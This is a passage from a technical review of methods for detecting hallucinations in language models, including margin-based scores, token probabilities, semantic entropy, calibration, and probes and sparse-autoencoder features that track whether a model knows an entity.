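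Without a bias, b is zero and the formula gives the origin for any weights. Llama-3.2-3B has no bias in its output layer, and Liu, Hou and colleagues report that this is typical of leading models. For such models, the score uses no statistic of the training data and depends on training only through the weights, as every token probability does.

With the mean at the origin, NCI reduces to the highest logit divided by the length of the activation. Current models typically rescale the activation just before the output layer, with a step such as RMSNorm that fixes its overall size and then multiplies each number by a learned factor. The length therefore varies much less than in an image classifier, so NCI is nearly proportional to the highest logit. In the toy example, (3, 1) and (30, 10) would become identical before they reached the output layer. The original NCI also added a term for the size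 of the activation, because familiar images tend to produce larger activations. Rescaling would weaken that term, and the language-model version leaves it out.

fDBD reduces to a margin. With k = 1, it is the lead of the first token over the second, divided by the distance between their weight vectors and by the length of the activation. This version scored 68.6 on CSQA with Llama. The best version used 1,000 rivals and scored 69.2, and perplexity scored 63.2. Comparing the top two tokens therefore accounts for 5.4 of the 6 points that fDBD gained.

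Liu and colleagues also tried computing the mean from real text, using activations from CSQA's training questions. NCI's performance fell from 66.1 to 62.8, slightly below perplexity. This was not a fair test of the true mean, because a few thousand commonsense questions are very different from a model's full training text. Still, NCI did worse with information about familiar text than without it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works by detecting unfamiliarity.

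Distance from the training mean did not work as a measure of unfamiliarity in image classifiers either. When Liu and Qin used it alone as a detector on a classifier trained on ImageNet, it scored between 42 and 59 on four sets of unfamiliar photographs, while fDBD scored between 84 and 94. Activations further from the mean tend to be further from the boundaries too, whether or not the image is familiar. fDBD corrects for this by dividing the distance to the boundaries by the distance from the mean.

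### The geometric case for unfamiliarity

A narrow margin could still be a sign of unfamiliar input, even if the score contains no record of the training data. Liu and Qin prove a version of this under idealised conditions. They assume that familiar activations form one round cluster per class, with the clusters spaced evenly around the mean and each one well inside its own region. Unfamiliar activations fall anywhere outside the clusters. Because the boundaries run through the gaps between clusters, unfamiliar activations lie closer to a boundary, on average, than familiar ones at the same distance from the mean. Within the limited range of distances the proof covers, a small margin in such a classifier is evidence that the input resembles nothing in the training data.

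The argument depends on tight clusters, which language models do not seem to have. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models meet none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, some tokens are far more common than others, training stops after a few passes through the data, and the same words can have different continuations. For example, over half the sequences in a collection of children's stories begin "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. When Wu and Papyan trained small models on these stories, activations for the same next token became less scattered as the models grew. However, the direct alignment between each token's mean activation and its weight vector, which NCI takes as its starting point, did not improve.

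Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the scatter in 14 pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance in activations was among positions with the same next token. For example, the activations just before the word "Paris" will differ a great deal between a sentence about capitals and one about a flight. Abrahao argues that this variation stores context and will not disappear with more training. Liu and Qin say that their detector needs only a tendency towards collapse, and the results on reasoning questions show that the scores work without tight clusters. But without tight clusters, the proof no longer justifies reading a small margin as unfamiliarity.

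A second argument is based on how easily a model's answer changes. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), Liu and several of the same colleagues added small random numbers to the activations in a model's later layers while it answered each question ten times, and measured how much the answers varied. In a case study, the noise raised the AUROC from 71.6 to 76.1. Adding this noise is roughly equivalent to making small changes to the model's parameters, so if an answer changes, similar models would disagree on it. fDBD estimates the same fragility without noise by calculating how small a change in the activations would alter the next token.

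This is similar to the disagreement between models that Madras and colleagues use to define extrapolation, but their method counts only changes that preserve the fit to the data, while noise and fDBD count any small change. If a user asks for any European capital, "Paris" and "Rome" may be almost tied, so fDBD would give the answer a high risk score even though the model has not extrapolated.

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and accept an unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's uncertainty shows whether it is unsure which known label fits, not whether the input is foreign. A network that separates cats from dogs may put an aeroplane firmly in one class because its training didn't reward it for noticing that aeroplanes are different. The objection seems right and also applies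 to fDBD, but it matters less here than in image recognition because the aim is to catch wrong answers, whether or not the subject is familiar.

Both scores probably measure how strongly the model prefers its chosen tokens. Liu and colleagues describe OOD detection and hallucination detection only as two ways of measuring uncertainty. Their experiments could not show more than this, because they labelled answers only as right or wrong. A direct test would use an open model with a searchable training corpus. Researchers could compare questions whose answers appear in the corpus with questions whose answers do not, and check whether fDBD separates the two groups when the token probabilities are the same.

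Steering experiments by Liu, Hou and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. While the model was writing its answers, they nudged the activations in a few layers to raise the squared NCI score. Across four sets of questions, this raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 2.6 points overall and by 14.4 points on the 5% of answers with the lowest token probabilities, though the gains on single sets were small compared with their margins of error. The nudge only strengthens a tendency already present in the layer, and it can't supply a missing fact. If the gains are real, the model could have avoided at least some of the low-scoring errors, which makes them more like recoverable errors than fabrications. The nudge was less effective on confident errors, and the researchers warn that it may reinforce them.

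## Do low token probabilities or disagreeing answers reveal fabrication?

Scores such as fDBD probably measure how strongly a model prefers the tokens it chose. Token probabilities measure that preference directly, and comparing several sampled answers gives a rough estimate of it without needing the probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why either method might expose a fabrication. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears so often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one the model samples may well be false.

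### Token probabilities and wording

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers graded detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores 73.0, the share of inaccurate sentences. The average log-probability of a sentence's tokens scored 83.2. The log-probability of its least likely token scored 87.5, perhaps because filler words affect the average more. But when the task was to find major errors in passages that were not wholly invented, the average did slightly better, at 38.9 against 35.9, with guessing at 29.7.

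Variation in wording distorts these scores even when the meaning of the answer stays the same. Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France, but writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% and "The capital of France is Paris" 25%. No single wording has a probability above 0.4, so a detector that uses only the probability of the text would wrongly classify the answer as uncertain.

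The probability of the chosen token also doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. In an example from *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026), the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The other half may belong to one other token or be spread across dozens, and a score based only on the chosen token's probability would be the same in both cases.

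The workaround of scoring a closed model's text with a separate open model performed poorly on the GPT-3 passages. LLaMA-30B's average log-probability scored 75.4, barely above guessing, while the average entropy of its next-token distributions scored 80.8.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another way around the wording problem is to ask the model whether an answer is true and give it only two choices. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then showed it the question again with the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The answer's score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

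They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, scores were typically close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples mostly made the scores better match how often answers were right, and did less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped a lot on short questions but less on programming and word problems.

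Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are the hardest for it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible. A fabricated birthday is an extreme case because the model that produced it has nothing to check it against.

Later results for P(True) vary widely between models. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.47 for Llama-2-7B on four sets of questions, all worse than guessing. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUROCs on the same sets were between 0.65 and 0.84.

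A user can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research on such answers. Work from 2023 found that for models trained to follow instructions, stated percentages were better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Work from 2024 found that the stated percentages tend to be overconfident, possibly because the models imitate how people express certainty. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-trained models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A detector might therefore work better if it presented the chatbot's answer as someone else's.

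### How later training changes confidence

Training after pretraining affects all of these signals. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, so when 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models did as well as large ones. Instruction-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

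Like Kalai and colleagues, they argue that pretraining removes miscalibration because this improves the model's predictions. For example, it shifts probability away from a meaning that gets 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time. Training by reward has a different goal, so it doesn't correct miscalibration in this way. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between answers.

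Researchers often measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found errors above 0.3 for every model it tested on mathematics, and training that rewards verifiably correct answers made the overconfidence worse. This effect seems to be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further fine-tuning of Qwen3 models, using their own correct solutions on open-ended tasks, reduced the average error to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879, whereas more reinforcement learning left the error at 0.135.

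A detector can work well even if its scores are poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected a model's overconfidence by raising its temperature to 2.5. With only two options, as in P(True), changing the temperature changes the scores but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

Overconfidence is a bigger problem for methods that count disagreements. The earlier model gave "raise", "cut" and "hold" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If later training multiplied its logits by 2.5, the reverse of that repair, the probability of "raise" would rise to 0.84, and the chance that ten samples all say "raise" would go from 0.6% to about 18%. A model that gives every date the same probability would be unaffected, because multiplying equal logits leaves them equal. Samples should therefore keep disagreeing most where the model has learned nothing about the answer, as with Kalai's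 birthday, and disagree less where a wrong answer was already somewhat more probable than the others.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, in three steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if the first is true the second must be too, and vice versa. A language model judges this with the question in view, since "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to the right question.
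3. Add up the probability p(c) of each group c and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of samples in the group, so token probabilities aren't needed. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30, if the samples give ten different birthdays, and falls to 0 if they all give the same answer, even if that answer is false. The standard version weights each answer by its length-adjusted probability and performed about as well as the simplest version.

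The 2024 experiments tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, biomedical, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions. Some of the questions normally come with a passage, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had it. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, so grouping added about 0.10. These models are now several generations old, and P(True) appeared to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

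Grouping answers also introduces errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are correct, but the method put them in separate groups because the second entails the first but the first doesn't entail the second. As a result, it flagged a correct answer.

Another limitation is that semantic entropy scores the question rather than the answer. In the 7–2–1 split, the risk score would be 0.80 whether the user saw the majority answer or the one that appeared once. SelfCheckGPT, developed by Manakul and colleagues, scores the answer itself. For each sentence of the answer, it asks a language model whether each sampled passage supports that sentence, and reports the share of passages that don't. The majority answer would get a risk of 0.3 and the lone answer 0.9. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction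 via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a newer method, CoCoA, which combines the model's confidence in its most likely answer with that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples.

With 20 samples per passage, SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 on the GPT-3 sentences, compared with 87.5 for the best token-probability score. On the harder task of finding major errors in partly accurate passages, it scored 53.2 against 38.9. Manakul and colleagues then replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article, which barely changed the first score (93.6) but raised the second to 65.3. Comparing samples therefore worked nearly as well as using the Wikipedia text when most sentences were wrong, but clearly worse when errors were mixed with accurate statements, presumably in part because the samples repeated some of the errors.

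Results on small recent models conflict. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation did best, with an AUROC of 0.688, and agreement between five samples scored 0.638. Semantic entropy was reversed, giving correct responses higher risk scores than hallucinated ones. The hallucination rate differed 37-fold between subject areas, so pooling the areas can reverse a score merely because the area with fewer errors has more varied answers.

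*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes an error that token entropy missed but disagreeing answers revealed. Qwen 0.5B had to choose the best ending for a passage and wrongly answered "D" with a token entropy of zero. Five samples, grouped by meaning, then gave D, A, B, D and C. Because they disagreed, the question was sent to a larger model, which answered correctly. However, the study reports a probability above 0.999 for each token in such answers, and ordinary samples from that distribution would almost never disagree. The five samples must have come from a different prompt or sampling setting, and that change, rather than the grouping by meaning, may have revealed the uncertainty.

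### Fewer samples, raw logits and learned patterns

Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and grouping them by meaning takes up to 90 entailment checks if all ten differ. Ciosek and colleagues reduce the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate. They start from a prior belief about how probability is spread over meanings and update it with each sample.

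They also make better use of token probabilities. If two samples are both "Portugal", the simple count gives an entropy of 0, regardless of how probable the model considered that text. But a probability of 0.95 for that exact text leaves at most 5% for answers with other meanings, while a probability of 0.3 leaves up to 70%. The Bayesian estimate is therefore close to zero in the first case and higher in the second. The system can also keep sampling on hard questions and stop early on easy ones.

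On average, it needed 41% fewer samples to match the original method's AUROC. The benefit is greatest when samples are scarce. Averaged over three models and four sets of questions, the Bayesian estimate scored 0.749 with two samples, compared with 0.677 for simple counting. With five samples the scores were 0.781 and 0.765. So the refinement makes detection much cheaper but barely raises the ceiling. (To cut the cost further, other researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer's activations.)

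Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, address the case where every sample agrees. Semantic entropy is then always 0, whether the answer is true or false, and they report that in some datasets nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong. Their method still groups the answers by meaning, but it scores a group by the logits of its tokens instead of their probabilities:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ z(xᵢₜ)

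where n is the number of samples, the first sum runs over the answers in the group, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and z is the logit of each token. A higher U means higher risk. Two tokens with logits of 3 and 1 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 13 and 11, because the softmax depends only on the differences. The logits keep the overall level, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign of how thoroughly training covered the subject.

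On English trivia and a set of Chinese questions, this raised the AUROC by 2.8 to 5.9 points over semantic entropy, from 70–77 to 75–81. On questions where all samples agreed, its AUROC was between 59 and 67, while that of semantic entropy is 50 by definition.

That is an improvement on the errors that sampling methods have most trouble detecting, but the evidence doesn't show that logits are the reason. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, and the plain log-probability of the answer might also separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly make their overall level meaningful. In six tests by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, averaging logits over a single answer beat averaging probabilities four times, by 2 to 4 points, and lost twice, once by 14.

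Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a detector called LOS-Net, a network with about a million parameters, on answers already marked right or wrong. For every token in an answer, LOS-Net receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in the language model's distribution, along with the probability and rank of the token the language model generated. The table compares LOS-Net with semantic entropy and with a similar network that received only the generated tokens' probabilities and ranks. Figures are AUROC multiplied by 100.

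| Model and task | Semantic entropy | Chosen tokens only | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, multi-step factual questions | 67.7 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B, film roles | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 |
| Mistral-7B, tone of film reviews | 62.4 | 89.6 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, multi-step factual questions | 65.6 | 66.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, film roles | 72.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, tone of film reviews | 75.0 | 85.5 | 90.6 |

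The largest gains are in judging whether a film review is positive or negative, where the model is given the whole text and doesn't have to recall a fact. On the factual tasks, LOS-Net beat semantic entropy by 2 to 7 points. LOS-Net needs only one answer and runs in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. It also works with just the 10 highest probabilities per token, which lowered its score by only about one point on the multi-step questions with Mistral.

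LOS-Net depends on marked answers. A trained LOS-Net did not beat simple probability scores when applied to a new model or a new set of questions without retraining, but it usually did after fine-tuning on the new material. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, so it is easier to use on subjects where nobody has collected any.

### Questions with several right answers

Asking a model to name a European capital can produce as much disagreement among its answers as asking for a birthday it doesn't know. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a more extreme example, asking for a composite number (one with smaller factors, like 12) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right 74% of the time, yet ten samples would be nearly all different.

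*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that detectors work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores for correct responses rise and overlap with the scores for errors. When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading without any sign of doubt, or to write something general enough to fit several, and the scores are lower than for wrong answers. A detector would then accept the answer even if the model chose a reading the user didn't intend.

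An earlier test suggests that multiple right answers are a bigger problem than ambiguity. In *MAQA* (2024), detectors' AUROC fell much more on questions with several right answers than on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Most AmbigQA questions read as though they have a single answer, so models treat them that way.

Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by clarifying the question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the calculation:

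H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + E[H(Y|X, C)]

where X is the question, Y the answer and C a clarification. The first term on the right is the disagreement between readings, which counts as aleatoric. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed, which counts as epistemic. If a model asked for the capital of Georgia answers Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half, the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Specifying the country or the US state removes all of it, so the model was not short of knowledge. Clarifying a question about Kalai's birthday removes nothing.

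This method works for ambiguous questions but not for questions with several correct answers. "Name a European capital" has only one reading, so the method attributes all the variation in the answers to missing knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* describes an alternative that includes the model's earlier answers in the prompt and measures how strongly later answers depend on them. If a model has learned the capitals of Europe, seeing "Paris" in the prompt should barely change its probability of naming Rome, whereas a model guessing a birthday may repeat the date it has just seen. The approach assumes that the model does not avoid repeating answers already in the prompt.

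### Why long reasoning is hard to compare

Checking whether answers entail each other works well when each answer makes a single claim. It fails to match correct solutions that use different methods, and two biographies may agree on a birthplace but differ on a degree. Resampling one sentence of a biography doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their career.

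Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. This beat both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. But checking 150 claims from 21 biographies of about 440 characters each took at least 450 extra answers. Each step of a long mathematical argument also depends on the steps before it, so a question about one step would have to include much of the argument.

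For problems with a definite result, a system can ignore the reasoning and compare only the final answers. Nakkiran and colleagues did this and found that calibration broke down on mathematics when models reasoned before answering, even in base models that were well calibrated when they answered at once. Their theory predicts this because calibration requires that a model can predict its spread of answers before writing the first token, and reasoning is meant to reach answers it could not have predicted. On school mathematics, base models' most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak majority, so a detector based on disagreement would have flagged many correct answers.

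The probabilities inside the reasoning are also hard to use. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that their usefulness depends on where in the reasoning they come from and how developers trained the model. After reinforcement learning, confidence was informative only once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs, early confidence was useful, but later in the reasoning higher confidence could mean a greater chance of error. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing among sampled answers using only confidence from the informative part of the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.1 points over a majority vote.

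## Do a model's internal states register that it does not know?

Token probabilities and repeated samples show only what comes out of a model's last layer. Earlier layers may contain signs of missing knowledge that never reach the output. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DRIFT* that the last few layers discard these signs because predicting the next token doesn't require them.

The simplest way to look for a signal of this kind is to train a probe. Researchers run many questions through the model, record an activation vector h for each, label each answer as right or wrong, and fit the formula

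p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated chance of an error, and w and b are numbers learned from the labels. The weights w point in one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (1, 1) gives a risk of 0.73 and (1, 3) gives 0.27.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

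x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction and each a is its strength. Training penalises every strength above zero, so only a few directions are active for any given token. Researchers call these directions features and say that a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. They work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it fires.

### Features for known and unknown names

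Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They accept that this sorting is rough, because a model can guess correctly or fail to recall something it has learned.

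They then recorded which features fired on the last token of each name. They scored each feature as a sign of an unknown name by taking the share of unknown names on which it fired minus the share of known names on which it fired. A feature that fired on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known films would score 0.6 for films. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

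This search found one feature for known names and another for unknown names, and the best candidates were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature fires on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

As a further check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature fired on 53% of these songs and the known-name feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% for Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, the unknown-name feature fired more often in all three models. But a detector relying on that feature in Gemma 2 2B would have missed nearly half the songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example because older songs share them.

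Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features only reflect how predictable the text is, since the words of a famous title are easier to predict than those of an obscure one. In a broad sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activity and token probabilities. Tokens on which the unknown-name feature was active did tend to have lower probabilities, so the two signals overlap a little.

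### Making a model refuse

A feature might correlate with missing knowledge without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers changed the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed 100 questions about unknown names:

x_new = x + αd

where d is the direction of the unknown-name feature and α sets the size of the push. They applied the push at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The model then refused to answer almost every time, for all four types of name. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in this direction, refusals became much rarer.

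The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse to answer. Later training the chat version to admit ignorance therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the base model already made.

The effect has limits. The push was large, about twice as long as the activation. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered model answered "Berlin, Germany". With α at 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, but with α at 500, which was within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

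Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some of Gemma 2 2B's attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, carry facts from the name to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous, so the feature also interferes with recall.

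### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Recognising a name is different from knowing the fact a question asks for. In these experiments, a basketball player counted as known if the model got his birthplace and one of his teams right, even if it got his birth date wrong. The features also fire on the name, before the model has processed the words that follow it.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suggests how this gap could lead to fabrication. The researchers traced circuits, chains of features that activate or suppress one another, and found some that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. These circuits determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and circuits for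 known names override this refusal, sometimes incorrectly. This can happen when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested.

DeepSeek-V3's answers about Adam Kalai's birthday may be an example. Kalai has written many papers, so his name is probably familiar to the model, but his birthday is not. This is a guess, because the study did not examine DeepSeek's circuits.

The experiments on Gemma and Llama support the general idea that recognition affects refusal, but they don't fully match the account of Claude. If known-name features switch off a default refusal, strengthening them should make refusals much rarer. Doing so reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama refused often enough for a large drop to be possible. The strongest known-name feature may play different roles in different models.

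*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later experiment described on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the tests beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its recognition features still works on this false association. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to whether the model has an answer stored, regardless of whether that answer is true.

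Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the specific fact. They examined activations at the end of the question, which may summarise everything the user asked. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, one feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation, such as the cause of a fire. The test excluded questions the model refused to answer, including almost all those about players.

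### Using a larger model to label missing knowledge

A trained probe can combine many features, but it needs labels. Ordinary prose is hard to label because a model's uncertain predictions don't always reflect missing knowledge. A model that knows about Vänern can still be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is", because many continuations are correct, whereas "Vänern is the largest lake in" has only one.

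Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model to produce the labels. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is nearly certain, they treat the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer's doctorate, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters hesitated between Max, Arnold and Albert as the first name of Oppenheimer's supervisor. A model with 30 billion was much more certain. (The supervisor was Max Born.)

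1. They selected tokens on which LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, which is like choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens.
2. They split these tokens into two groups. On one group LLaMA 65B had an entropy near zero, and on the other its entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits.
3. They balanced the groups by the preceding token, because both models tend to be uncertain after a full stop, for example.
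4. They trained a linear probe to predict the group from the small model's activations alone.

On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best threshold on the small model's own entropy. Without further training, the probe also scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, and 0.88 on question-and-answer forum posts. These results are good evidence that activations distinguish questions with one answer from open ones, which token probabilities alone cannot do.

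The task was easier than real use, because the researchers left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain and used equal numbers from each group. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. In a summary for general readers, Ahdritz and colleagues write that their probes still miss too many cases on realistic, unbalanced text.

The training labels are also least reliable for facts that neither model has seen, which matters for detecting fabrication. If no document gives Kalai's birthday, the large model will be as uncertain as the small one, and the method will group the question with those that have many right answers. The probe might still flag the question, because it resembles questions about birthdays that the large model knows.

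Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put a possible answer into the prompt, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", and repeated the question. The idea is that a model copies more when it lacks the fact, as with putting a model's earlier answers into the prompt. The method separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.70 for LLaMA 7B, but it was little better than guessing for the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt.

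### Predicting disagreement from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. For each training question, they stored activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They labelled each question high or low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong, and the trained probe needs only one answer per question.

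The probes identified high-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

A test with added context suggests that the probe tracks the model's real uncertainty. Llama-2-7B answered 26% of one set of trivia questions correctly without context and 78% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

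The probes detected false answers less well than semantic entropy itself. On familiar kinds of questions, the semantic entropy probes did about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but on new question sets they scored about 2 to 10 points higher.

### Marking invented names as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag individual names, dates and citations within long answers. They asked models for detailed answers about subjects such as people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names and other specifics, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information to judge. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

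Their linear probe gives every token a risk score as the model writes it. A name or phrase gets the score of its riskiest token, since only part of it may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". A second version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, with a method called LoRA. It detects more errors but can change what the model writes, so its training includes a penalty that limits such changes.

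The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first column gives the better of two simple scores, perplexity and token entropy.

| Test set | Token probabilities | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

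The training data contained no questions from the medical or mathematics sets. The advantage is large on long answers, where sampling methods are most awkward to use. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored just below semantic entropy on mathematics (0.845 against 0.852) and below token entropy on trivia.

The labels contain many errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labelling errors can lower a good probe's score. They can also raise it, because the same system labelled the long answers used for training and testing, so a probe could score higher by learning the system's recurring errors. Perplexity would not gain this advantage.

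Even the LoRA probe found only about 70% of hallucinated details in long answers when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of supported details.

### Estimating the risk before the answer

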